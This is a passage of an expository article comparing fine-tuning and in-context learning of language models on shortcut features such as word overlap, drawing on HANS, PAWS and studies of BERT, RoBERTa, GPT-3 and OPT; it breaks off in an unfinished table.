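# Do In-Context Learners Avoid Shortcut Features or Pick Them Up from Pretraining?

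## Shortcut features, fine-tuning and learning from a prompt

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning system solves a task using a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but does not make that answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using how common the disease was there.

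People adapt a language model to a task mainly by fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled examples, while in-context learning leaves the model unchanged and puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, the text given to the model. Researchers have long found that fine-tuned models learn shortcuts. Some have argued that prompted models don't, because a handful of examples is too little to learn a shortcut from, and early comparisons of the very large model GPT-3 with much smaller fine-tuned models seemed to support this. But a prompted model might already have learned a shortcut during its original training.

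### The president and the doctor

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis follows from it. The running example comes from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019). "The president advised the doctor" does not entail "The doctor advised the president", though both sentences use the same words.

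The intended feature is the property that determines the right answer. For this pair, it is whether the second sentence follows from the first, which depends on who advised whom. A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in some data without determining the right answer. The obvious candidate here is word overlap, because in many collections of sentence pairs, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from it. This link between overlap and the label "entailment" is a spurious correlation, which can hold in one dataset but not in another.

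Testing a model on data that resembles its training data does not expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. In the original layout, both rules give the same answers. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the rule to learn, and it is the intended rule because people expect it.

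### MNLI and HANS

The usual training set for natural language inference is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. For each premise, they asked paid workers to write one sentence that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one that could be either (neutral), so the three labels occur in equal numbers. The corpus has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training.

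A worker who needs a sentence that must be true can easily get one by deleting words from the premise. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, infer that workers tended to do this, since the entailed hypotheses are shorter on average than the neutral ones. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that among MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 fit the rule "same words, therefore entailed" and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right about nine times in ten. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a separate shortcut about the word "not", so they may not stop it from relying on the first rule.

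McCoy and colleagues then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, meaning test data in which a known shortcut gives wrong answers on some or all items. HANS targets three rules of thumb.

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The president and the doctor are a counterexample.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but the actor did not dance.
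- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, but McCoy and colleagues kept the test items for the three rules separate. They wrote ten sentence templates per rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model would not reject a hypothesis just because it was odd. HANS has only two labels, so a model's "contradiction" and "neutral" predictions both count as "non-entailment".

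A model that always follows the shortcut labels every HANS example "entailment". It scores 100% on the entailment half, 0% on the non-entailment half and 50% overall, the same as random guessing. People find HANS harder than MNLI but do about equally well on both halves. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailments and 77% on the non-entailments, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

### QQP and PAWS

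The other pair of datasets concerns paraphrase. QQP, the Quora Question Pairs, holds about 400,000 pairs of questions, each labelled for whether the two questions mean the same thing. *GLUE* (2018), a widely used collection of language tests that includes QQP, reports that 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases. Most of these are related questions with different wording. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. High word overlap therefore predicts the paraphrase label here too.

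PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) supplies pairs that QQP lacks, in which the sentences share most of their words but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues used a program to swap words or phrases of the same grammatical type within a sentence, and kept the result only if a language model scored it about as natural as the original. For example, "Can a good person become bad?" was made from "Can a bad person become good?" Human annotators corrected or rejected clumsy sentences. Five people then judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. For a second part of the dataset, drawn from Wikipedia, they also translated sentences into German and back, which produces mostly paraphrases and so helps balance the labels. They did not do this for the Quora part, PAWS-QQP, and only 31.3% of its 12,665 pairs are paraphrases.

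Experiments usually test on 677 of these pairs, an even smaller share of which are paraphrases. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, report that their best model correctly classified 93.7% of the paraphrases, 42.0% of the non-paraphrases and 56.6% of all pairs, which implies that about 28% of the test pairs are paraphrases. A model that always follows the shortcut therefore scores about 28% on PAWS-QQP and one that always answers "no" scores about 72%, so a 50% score can't be interpreted as it would be on HANS.

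### What changes when a model learns a task

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, sets these weights using a broad body of text. Many models then go through instruction tuning, which is further training on a large number of tasks phrased as instructions.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. After each batch of examples, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct labels more probable. This produces a new model, typically specialized for that task.

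In-context learning changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed, so whatever the model picks up from the prompt is lost once the prompt is removed. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. A fixed pattern turns each labelled example into text, called a demonstration. For instance, the pattern can consist of the premise, the word "Question", the hypothesis and then "Yes or No?", with "Yes" standing for entailment. The prompt contains several demonstrations followed by the test pair without its answer, and the researcher checks whether the model gives "Yes" or "No" the higher probability.

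In zero-shot use, neither changes. The model gets the question with no demonstrations and no fine-tuning on the task.

The two methods also usually differ in how many examples they use. Fine-tuning on MNLI can draw on nearly 400,000 examples, whereas the OPT models that Mosbach and colleagues studied accept prompts of at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even 32 examples from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, exceed that limit. Later models accept longer prompts. A researcher can also fine-tune on only sixteen examples, and a comparison that changes both the method and the number of examples cannot show which one caused a difference in results.

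### How the first fine-tuned models did on HANS

BERT, a pretrained model Google released in 2018, was among the best systems of its day. After McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the three rules give the right answer, but between 4% and 16% where they give the wrong one. It scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as the president and doctor pair. Three older designs without pretraining scored between 1% and 11% on the half of HANS where the rules give the wrong answer.

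Ignorance of grammar is unlikely to explain BERT's failures on HANS, since earlier tests had shown that it could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to MNLI. They tested this by adding 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. Some of the improvement came from familiarity with the templates, since results were uneven when they withheld certain templates from training. On one type of true entailment with a passive premise, BERT fell to 0% after training on similar-looking pairs that were not entailments.

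Chance also affected the results. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data, but their scores on the subject-object exchanges ranged from 0% to 66%.

These results are now out of date. By 2022, Bandel and colleagues had reported that RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with more pretraining, reached 99.6% and 92.4% on the two halves of HANS's lexical-overlap section after six passes through MNLI. PAWS-QQP remained harder, with a best total of 56.6% in their experiments.

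### Two gaps that can disagree

Researchers summarize such results with two measures. The generalization gap is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on the challenge set. The shortcut gap uses only the challenge set and is accuracy where the shortcut gives the right answer minus accuracy where it gives the wrong one. Four invented models, tested on a balanced challenge set with two labels, illustrate how much the two gaps can differ (all figures are percentages or percentage points).

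| Invented model | Ordinary test | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Challenge average | Generalization gap | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the shortcut on the challenge set | 90 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Guesses on the challenge set | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Weak at everything | 55 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| Mostly sound | 90 | 95 | 75 | 85 | 5 | 20 |

The generalization gap is the same for the model that follows the shortcut and the model that guesses, although only the first uses overlap. It is also the same for the weak model and the mostly sound one, since a model that does poorly everywhere has little accuracy to lose. The gap also depends on label balance. On PAWS-QQP, the shortcut follower would average about 28% instead of 50%, so its gap would grow from 40 to 62 points with no change in its behaviour.

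One limitation of the shortcut gap is that it can shrink without the model getting much better at the task. Bandel and colleagues measured the smaller version of BERT on the lexical-overlap section of HANS after one pass through MNLI and again after six. After one pass it scored 97.3% and 3.6% on the two halves, a shortcut gap of 93.7 points. After six it scored 62.0% and 43.5%, a gap of 18.5 points. The average over both halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, so the model relied much less on the shortcut but still did little better than guessing.

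A large shortcut gap can mislead too. In HANS, every item on which the shortcut succeeds has the label "entailment", so a model that leans towards "Yes" for any reason produces the same pattern as one that relies on word overlap. BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI rules this out, because always answering "entailment" would get about a third of that test right. Mediocre accuracy on ordinary data would not rule it out for a prompted model. It is safest to report accuracy on ordinary data and on each half of the challenge set, so that readers can calculate the gaps themselves.

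### Learned from the examples, or already there

Suppose a prompted model answers that "The president advised the doctor" entails "The doctor advised the president." It may have learned to associate word overlap with entailment from its demonstrations, if every high-overlap pair among them was an entailment. Or it may have already tended to treat sentences with the same words as equivalent, and kept that tendency despite the demonstrations. The wrong answer would be the same either way, so a model could fail on HANS even if it were unable to learn a shortcut from sixteen examples.

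Telling whether a model learned a shortcut from the prompt or already had it requires an experiment that varies the examples and holds the model fixed. If the shortcut gap is wider when overlap predicts the label in the demonstrations than when it does not, the difference comes from the prompt. A gap that appears zero-shot was there before the model saw any demonstrations, but it did not necessarily come from pretraining. If the instruction-tuning tasks included MNLI or QQP, the model may have learned the shortcut from them, much as BERT did.

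For fine-tuned models, there is evidence that both the fine-tuning data and pretraining affect reliance on shortcuts. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, removed from MNLI the non-entailments with the highest word overlap, which contradict the overlap shortcut. Accuracy on HANS fell towards chance for most of the pretrained models but did not change when the same number of random pairs was removed, so the fine-tuning examples clearly mattered. Bandel and colleagues, however, found that larger models relied on overlap less than smaller ones after fine-tuning on identical data. They suspect that this advantage comes from pretraining, since the larger models were already better at predicting improbable sentences before fine-tuning.

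## The argument that few examples protect against shortcuts

The argument that prompting protects a model from shortcuts has three premises:

1. Fine-tuned models learn their shortcuts from narrow labelled data during fine-tuning.
2. A handful of demonstrations is too little to teach a model a shortcut.
3. The pretrained model does not itself favour the shortcut.

If all three premises are true, prompted models should rely on shortcuts less than fine-tuned ones do. In the case of the president and the doctor, premise 1 means BERT gets the pair wrong because it learned from MNLI to associate shared words with entailment. Premise 2 means sixteen MNLI pairs in a prompt are too few for GPT-3 to learn the same association. The argument also needs premise 3, because GPT-3 might have the shortcut before it gets the prompt.

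Premise 2 could hold because the examples are few or because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. If the small number of examples protects the model, fine-tuning on sixteen examples should be about as safe as prompting with sixteen, and a prompt with a thousand demonstrations should be risky. If the fixed weights protect it, the thousand-demonstration prompt should be safe, but fine-tuning on sixteen examples may not be.

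### What Brown and colleagues claimed

The argument goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. They wanted to avoid fine-tuning partly because labelled data is hard to collect for every new task, and partly because people can learn most language tasks from a short instruction or a few examples. They were also concerned about shortcuts, and argued that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model (roughly, the range of patterns it can represent) and the narrowness of its training data. Fine-tuning a pretrained model combines the two, because researchers make the model large enough to absorb a broad body of text and then train it on one narrow task. Brown and colleagues cited the HANS results as evidence that such models can generalize poorly, and warned that human-level benchmark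 scores may exaggerate how well a fine-tuned model does the underlying task.

This is close to premise 1, but their claim about demonstrations is weaker than premise 2. The advantages they listed for prompting with demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 of them, include a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution" from a large fine-tuning dataset, so some potential remains. They also left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or only recognizes one from pretraining. Premise 2 is more plausible if models only recognize tasks, because a model that uses its demonstrations only to identify the task would not learn a new rule from them, good or bad.

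Their paper includes Premise 3 as a condition. They expected zero-shot prompting to avoid spurious correlations, except any widespread in the pretraining text. Word overlap might be one of these, since sentences that share most of their words often have similar meanings.

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with other models that had been fine-tuned. They left fine-tuning GPT-3 itself to future work, so they did not compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same model. With demonstrations, GPT-3 was only slightly behind the best fine-tuned models on many tasks and occasionally beat them, but it did poorly on some natural language inference data.

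### Fine-tuning a model that starts without the shortcut

The best support for premise 1 comes from Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They tested RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning. Because RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in missing words, they could test it zero-shot by writing each MNLI pair as the premise, a question mark, a blank and then the hypothesis, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the blank. They then fine-tuned the model in the same format on between 16 and 512 examples for each of MNLI's three labels, or up to 1,536 in total. They drew five random samples at each size and reported the median result.

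They did the same with QQP and PAWS, and with another inference dataset, SNLI, and its challenge set, the Scramble Test. The Scramble Test contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for QQP and PAWS, where it gives F1. F1 combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. The last column is for a modified form of fine-tuning.

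| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, 512 per label | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

On all three tasks, fine-tuning raised the ordinary score by more than 30 points and lowered the challenge score. The change was clearest in the lexical-overlap section of HANS, where accuracy reached 100% on entailments and fell below 10% on non-entailments, close to the result of always following the shortcut. Three other prompt wordings gave similar results. RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT showed the same pattern on HANS but started from lower scores, falling from 55–58% to about 50%.

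A larger training set usually means more updates to the weights, so Utama and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data to separate the two effects. When they trained on 32 examples per label for as many steps as one pass through 512 per label, HANS accuracy stayed higher than with 512. The number of examples therefore mattered more than the number of updates. But even with 32 per label, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments dropped early in training and then levelled off.

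That early drop counts against the idea that having few examples is enough protection. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, only about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs have a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise. A random sample of 96 pairs would contain fewer than one such pair on average. RoBERTa probably learned the shortcut from pairs with partial overlap, which are much more common.

### What the weight penalty recovered

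Utama and colleagues interpreted the drop as forgetting, meaning that fine-tuning overwrites useful things the model learned in pretraining. If so, keeping the weights close to their original values should preserve some of the accuracy on HANS. They therefore trained the model to minimize

$$L = \alpha L_{FT} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{FT}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability. $\theta_i$ is the current value of one weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its value before fine-tuning, so the sum grows as the weights move away from their starting values. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 5,000, controls the size of the penalty. The balance between the two terms depends on $\alpha$, which rises along an S-shaped curve during training and passes one half after 60% of the steps. The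 penalty therefore has most influence early on and the ordinary loss towards the end.

The penalty raised HANS accuracy to 60.2%, recovering 5.4 of the 7.8 points that ordinary fine-tuning had lost, but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. It recovered only about a third of the loss on PAWS and the Scramble Test. Freezing the lowest 18 layers of the network worked slightly better on HANS (61.6%), but it lowered MNLI accuracy by almost eight points and made the Scramble Test result worse.

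### A model that barely does the task

One objection is that the zero-shot model was hardly doing natural language inference. It scored 51.1% on MNLI, where random guessing gets about 33%, and a model that hasn't learned a task may not have learned a shortcut for it either. Its higher score on HANS is also misleading, because HANS has only two labels, so random guessing gets 50%.

One way to allow for this is to rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100. The zero-shot model then scores 27 on MNLI and 25 on HANS, while the fine-tuned model scores 76 and 10. So the zero-shot model is about equally weak on both, and it doesn't look especially robust.

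The experiment still supports premise 1, because the zero-shot model had some ability on HANS and lost much of it after fine-tuning. Guessing or favouring one answer would score no more than 50% on average, so RoBERTa must have been able to tell some entailments from non-entailments to score 62.6% zero-shot. The experiment is weaker evidence that prompting is a good alternative, because Utama and colleagues put no demonstrations in the prompt, and few people would choose a model that scores 51% on MNLI over one that scores 84%.

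### Comparing models that are equally good at the ordinary task

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, accounted for differences in ability by comparing models with the same ordinary performance. They tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets drawn from sources including Amazon reviews, school textbooks and medical articles. All except the zero-shot models had adapted to the task using SQuAD examples, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

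Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score predicts the average score on the other datasets quite well, so the researchers fitted a trend line to these models' scores. They call a model's distance above this line its effective robustness. It measures how much better the model does on unfamiliar data than one would expect from a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

Zero-shot and in-context models were well above the line, and they lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than fine-tuned models did. But the fine-tuned models reached higher SQuAD scores, which made up for the difference. The model with the highest SQuAD score was fully fine-tuned. It scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model and did about as well on the other datasets.

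The study also has evidence on why prompting might help. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-style models to write out their answers, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024. That fits the view that more narrow data does more harm. But having few examples was not enough by itself. Some models fine-tuned on few examples, with a new output layer trained from scratch to mark where the answer starts and ends in the passage, were no more robust than those fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. The researchers suggest that a model keeps some of its zero-shot robustness if it continues to answer in text, as it did in pretraining.

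Awadalla and colleagues tried several methods that train a small set of existing or added weights and freeze the rest. The resulting models were no more robust than ordinarily fine-tuned ones. This is evidence against the idea that leaving the weights alone protects a model, but it does not refute it, because small changes to a network can have large effects on its answers. Utama and colleagues' penalty, which did help, limits how far the weights move rather than how many can change.

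None of these datasets isolates a shortcut. A model fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages could do worse on medical articles because it relied on a shortcut or because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. The advantage of prompting also did not extend to every model. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with web search results, only the larger GPT-J and OPT-175B had extra robustness in the zero-shot and in-context settings.

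### How much a few demonstrations can teach

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, ran two experiments that give conflicting evidence on premise 2. Both used code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, with eight demonstrations. In one, they tested the model on six question-answering datasets, taking the demonstrations either from those datasets or from six different ones. The average F1 score was 77.2 in both cases. They suggest that the demonstrations mainly serve to specify the task. If so, a biased set of demonstrations might do little harm.

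The other experiment used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Each question comes with a short passage and includes an option such as "Cannot be determined", which is correct only for ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't give enough information to answer. With a balanced set of demonstrations, GPT-3 got 96.8% of the ambiguous questions right and 76.0% of the others. Si and colleagues then used only ambiguous questions as demonstrations, all with the correct neutral answer. Accuracy rose to 99.9% on ambiguous questions but fell to 13.2% on the others, well below the 43.2% that the model got on those with no demonstrations.

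All eight of those demonstrations had the right label, but they also fit the rule "always give the neutral answer", and GPT-3 mostly followed it. So a handful of examples can teach a model a rule that is too narrow. That rule is very simple, however, because it ignores the question, and a feature such as word overlap may be harder to pick up from eight examples.

A test on HANS also casts doubt on this argument. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) credits Brown and colleagues with suggesting that learning from a prompt could overcome overfitting to narrow data, and tests the idea on a 530-billion-parameter model with demonstrations taken from HANS itself. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations when they could include the same grammatical construction as the test pair. When the researchers excluded that construction from the prompt, adding demonstrations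 generally lowered accuracy, except in the largest and most thoroughly pretrained versions. They concluded that in-context learning does not automatically solve overfitting, because the model did best when its demonstrations resembled the test.

Their results also bear on premise 3. By default, the model relied on lexical overlap and shared subsequences. Part of the problem was a strong bias towards one of the two answers, and this bias depended heavily on the mix of labels in the prompt. By adding demonstrations and correcting for the bias, the researchers raised accuracy on HANS from 70.2% with two demonstrations to 78.6%. The model had therefore learned more of the relevant grammar than its first answers suggested.

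### GPT-3 and fine-tuned models on HANS

Si and colleagues also compared code-davinci-002, prompted with 16 random demonstrations from MNLI or QQP, with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the full training sets. They expected prompting to be more robust because it preserves the pretrained weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the generalization gap in percentage points.

| | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 16 demonstrations |
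|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Generalization gap | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |
| Generalization gap | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

RoBERTa scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-3 on HANS, but GPT-3's generalization gap from MNLI to HANS was about a fifth the size of RoBERTa's, and Si and colleagues concluded that prompting GPT-3 was more robust. GPT-3's gap was smaller only because it scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI. The different numbers of labels in the two datasets also make GPT-3's gap look relatively smaller. When scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, GPT-3 falls from 66 on MNLI to 51 on HANS, and RoBERTa falls from 84 to 54. GPT-3's loss is then about half of RoBERTa's.

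Si and colleagues' appendix breaks down GPT-3's accuracy by the three rules of thumb that HANS targets. The shortcut gaps and averages below are calculated from those accuracies.

| HANS section | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Shortcut gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | −9.0 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 30.3 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| Average | 86.4 | 64.3 | 22.1 |

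So a generalization gap of 2.3 points occurred alongside a shortcut gap of 22 points. On the lexical-overlap section, which includes pairs like the president and the doctor, GPT-3 did better where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so it shows no sign of using the shortcut there. On the constituent section, it was wrong more often than right when the shortcut was wrong. For example, it would often have accepted that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". A general preference for answering "Yes" does not explain this, since it would have lowered accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments too.

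Si and colleagues thought these remaining biases were most likely due to pretraining, which would make premise 3 false for two of the three rules. They didn't run GPT-3 on HANS without demonstrations or otherwise test this explanation. The demonstrations seem an unlikely source of the biases, because complete overlap is so rare in MNLI that about nine out of ten random sets of 16 pairs would contain no hypothesis made up entirely of its premise's words. That rarity also limits what the experiment can show about premise 2. GPT-3 may have avoided learning the overlap shortcut from its prompt only because the prompt contained few or no examples of it.

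### GPT-3 and fine-tuned models on PAWS

On PAWS, GPT-3 beat both fine-tuned models by more than 30 points. However, a model can score well on one part of PAWS, PAWS-QQP, by labelling almost every pair as not a paraphrase. Si and colleagues do not state which part they used, but the fine-tuned models' low scores suggest it was PAWS-QQP. Zhang and colleagues report that 44.2% of pairs in the Wikipedia part are paraphrases, so a model that labelled every pair there as a paraphrase would score higher than BERT and RoBERTa did. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found a low score for BERT, 32.2%, on the usual 677 pairs from PAWS-QQP.

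If Si and colleagues used those 677 pairs, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%. GPT-3 scored 73.7%, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it told paraphrases from non-paraphrases when the words were the same or rejected nearly every pair. Separate scores for the two labels would show which it did, but Si and colleagues give them only for HANS.

The result shows that GPT-3 followed the shortcut less than the fine-tuned models. To reach 73.7%, it must have rejected at least 63% of the non-paraphrases, even if it accepted every true paraphrase. RoBERTa can have rejected at most 55% of them, and only if it got every true paraphrase wrong. GPT-3 was not answering "no" to everything in general, since that would have scored about 63% on QQP, where it scored 83.5%.

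Si and colleagues repeated the test with fewer demonstrations and with two other versions of GPT-3.

| Model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 |

When the number of demonstrations increased from 4 to 16, GPT-3's accuracy rose on QQP and fell on PAWS. Utama and colleagues found the same pattern when fine-tuning on more examples. GPT-3 may have been starting to learn the overlap shortcut from its prompt, which would contradict premise 2. But the extra demonstrations could also have made it more likely to answer "paraphrase" for any pair, and one comparison between two prompts is not much evidence for either explanation.

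A short prompt didn't protect every model, as the other two did far worse with the same number of demonstrations. Text-curie-001, the smallest, has a narrower gap between the two tests than code-davinci-002 with 16 demonstrations, but only because it did poorly on both. Its scores are close to the 37% and 28% that a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Text-davinci-001 could do the ordinary task to some extent, but scored only 42.4% on PAWS, about three points more than fine-tuned RoBERTa.

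Si and colleagues said they did not know why GPT-3's generalization gaps were small, and listed prompting, the training data, the training objective and the model's architecture as possible causes. GPT-3 was also far larger than the BERT and RoBERTa models they compared it with.

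## Fine-tuning and prompting compared on equal terms

GPT-3 lost less accuracy on HANS and PAWS than fine-tuned models did, but it was about 500 times the size of RoBERTa-large and used sixteen labelled examples instead of hundreds of thousands. Either difference could explain the result. To measure the effect of prompting itself, researchers have to change only the method. The closest attempt on HANS found no general advantage for prompting. The studies that did find one mostly compared unequal models or tested a different kind of generalization.

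### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting uses the same model, the same number of examples, similar effort, and the same measurements for both. If any of these differs, its effect can be mistaken for a difference between the two methods.

Differences in model size can make prompting look better than fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues prompted OPT-30B (30 billion weights) with sixteen RTE examples and fine-tuned OPT-350M, which is about the size of RoBERTa-large, on sixteen. The prompted model scored 9 points higher on the lexical-overlap section of HANS. When they fine-tuned OPT-30B as well, it came within 2 points of the prompted version, so most of the 9-point gap came from model size.

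The number of examples can distort a comparison in either direction. A large, narrow dataset gives a model more opportunity to learn both a shortcut and the task. A model fine-tuned on very few examples may do badly at everything.

Effort is harder to equalize, because fine-tuning requires choices that prompting doesn't, such as how fast to change the weights and how many passes to make through the data. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 7 billion weights on tasks with a hidden pattern, such as answers that depend on whether a number is odd or even. The models picked up the pattern much better from a prompt than from fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used thousands of times more examples. But the fine-tuning consisted of a single pass through the data, as Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning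 in Large Language Models*. The number of passes also matters on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for three passes, following earlier work, but reports that going beyond ten significantly improved its HANS results in every setting.

The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tested LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned Alpaca versions on ANLI, an inference dataset written by people to fool earlier models. They tried 1,536 combinations of model, wording, demonstrations and other settings. Accuracy for the large models ranged from below chance to 67%, and the wording of the test question had by far the largest effect.

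The choice of metric can also favour one method. A prompted model may assign "Yes" a higher probability for entailed pairs than for other pairs, but still answer "Yes" too often. Fine-tuning can correct this bias, so accuracy can make the prompted model look worse at judging entailment than it is.

### Sixteen examples and seven sizes of model

Mosbach and colleagues controlled for most of these differences. They used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same data. They gave each model sixteen examples from RTE or MNLI, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and repeated every test with ten random samples. The challenge set was the lexical-overlap section of HANS. They left out MNLI's neutral pairs so that guessing scores about 50% on all three datasets. This avoids the problem with the GPT-3 comparison, which set a test with three labels against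 one with two.

For fine-tuning, they had the model answer "Yes" or "No" in text, as it does when prompted, and trained it for forty passes through the sixteen examples. Fine-tuning changes the model at every update, so researchers save versions along the way, called checkpoints, and have to choose one. The table shows HANS accuracy after fine-tuning minus accuracy after prompting, in percentage points, for models of the same size. The first two columns of results use the checkpoint that did best on ordinary RTE or MNLI data, and the last two use the one that did best on HANS.

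| Model size | RTE, chosen on RTE | MNLI, chosen on MNLI | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

When checkpoints were chosen on ordinary data, fine-tuning clearly beat prompting at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two did not differ significantly at 30 billion. The two smallest models, left out of the table, scored about the same with either method, but only because both scores were close to chance.

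The table gives each model's approximate average accuracy in per cent, which the differences between models do not show on their own. Mosbach and colleagues report the averages for the prompted OPT-30B, and combining these with the differences gives estimates for the other models. Checkpoints were chosen on ordinary data.

| Model and source of examples | Prompted, ordinary test | Prompted, HANS | Fine-tuned, ordinary test | Fine-tuned, HANS |
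|---|---|---|---|---|
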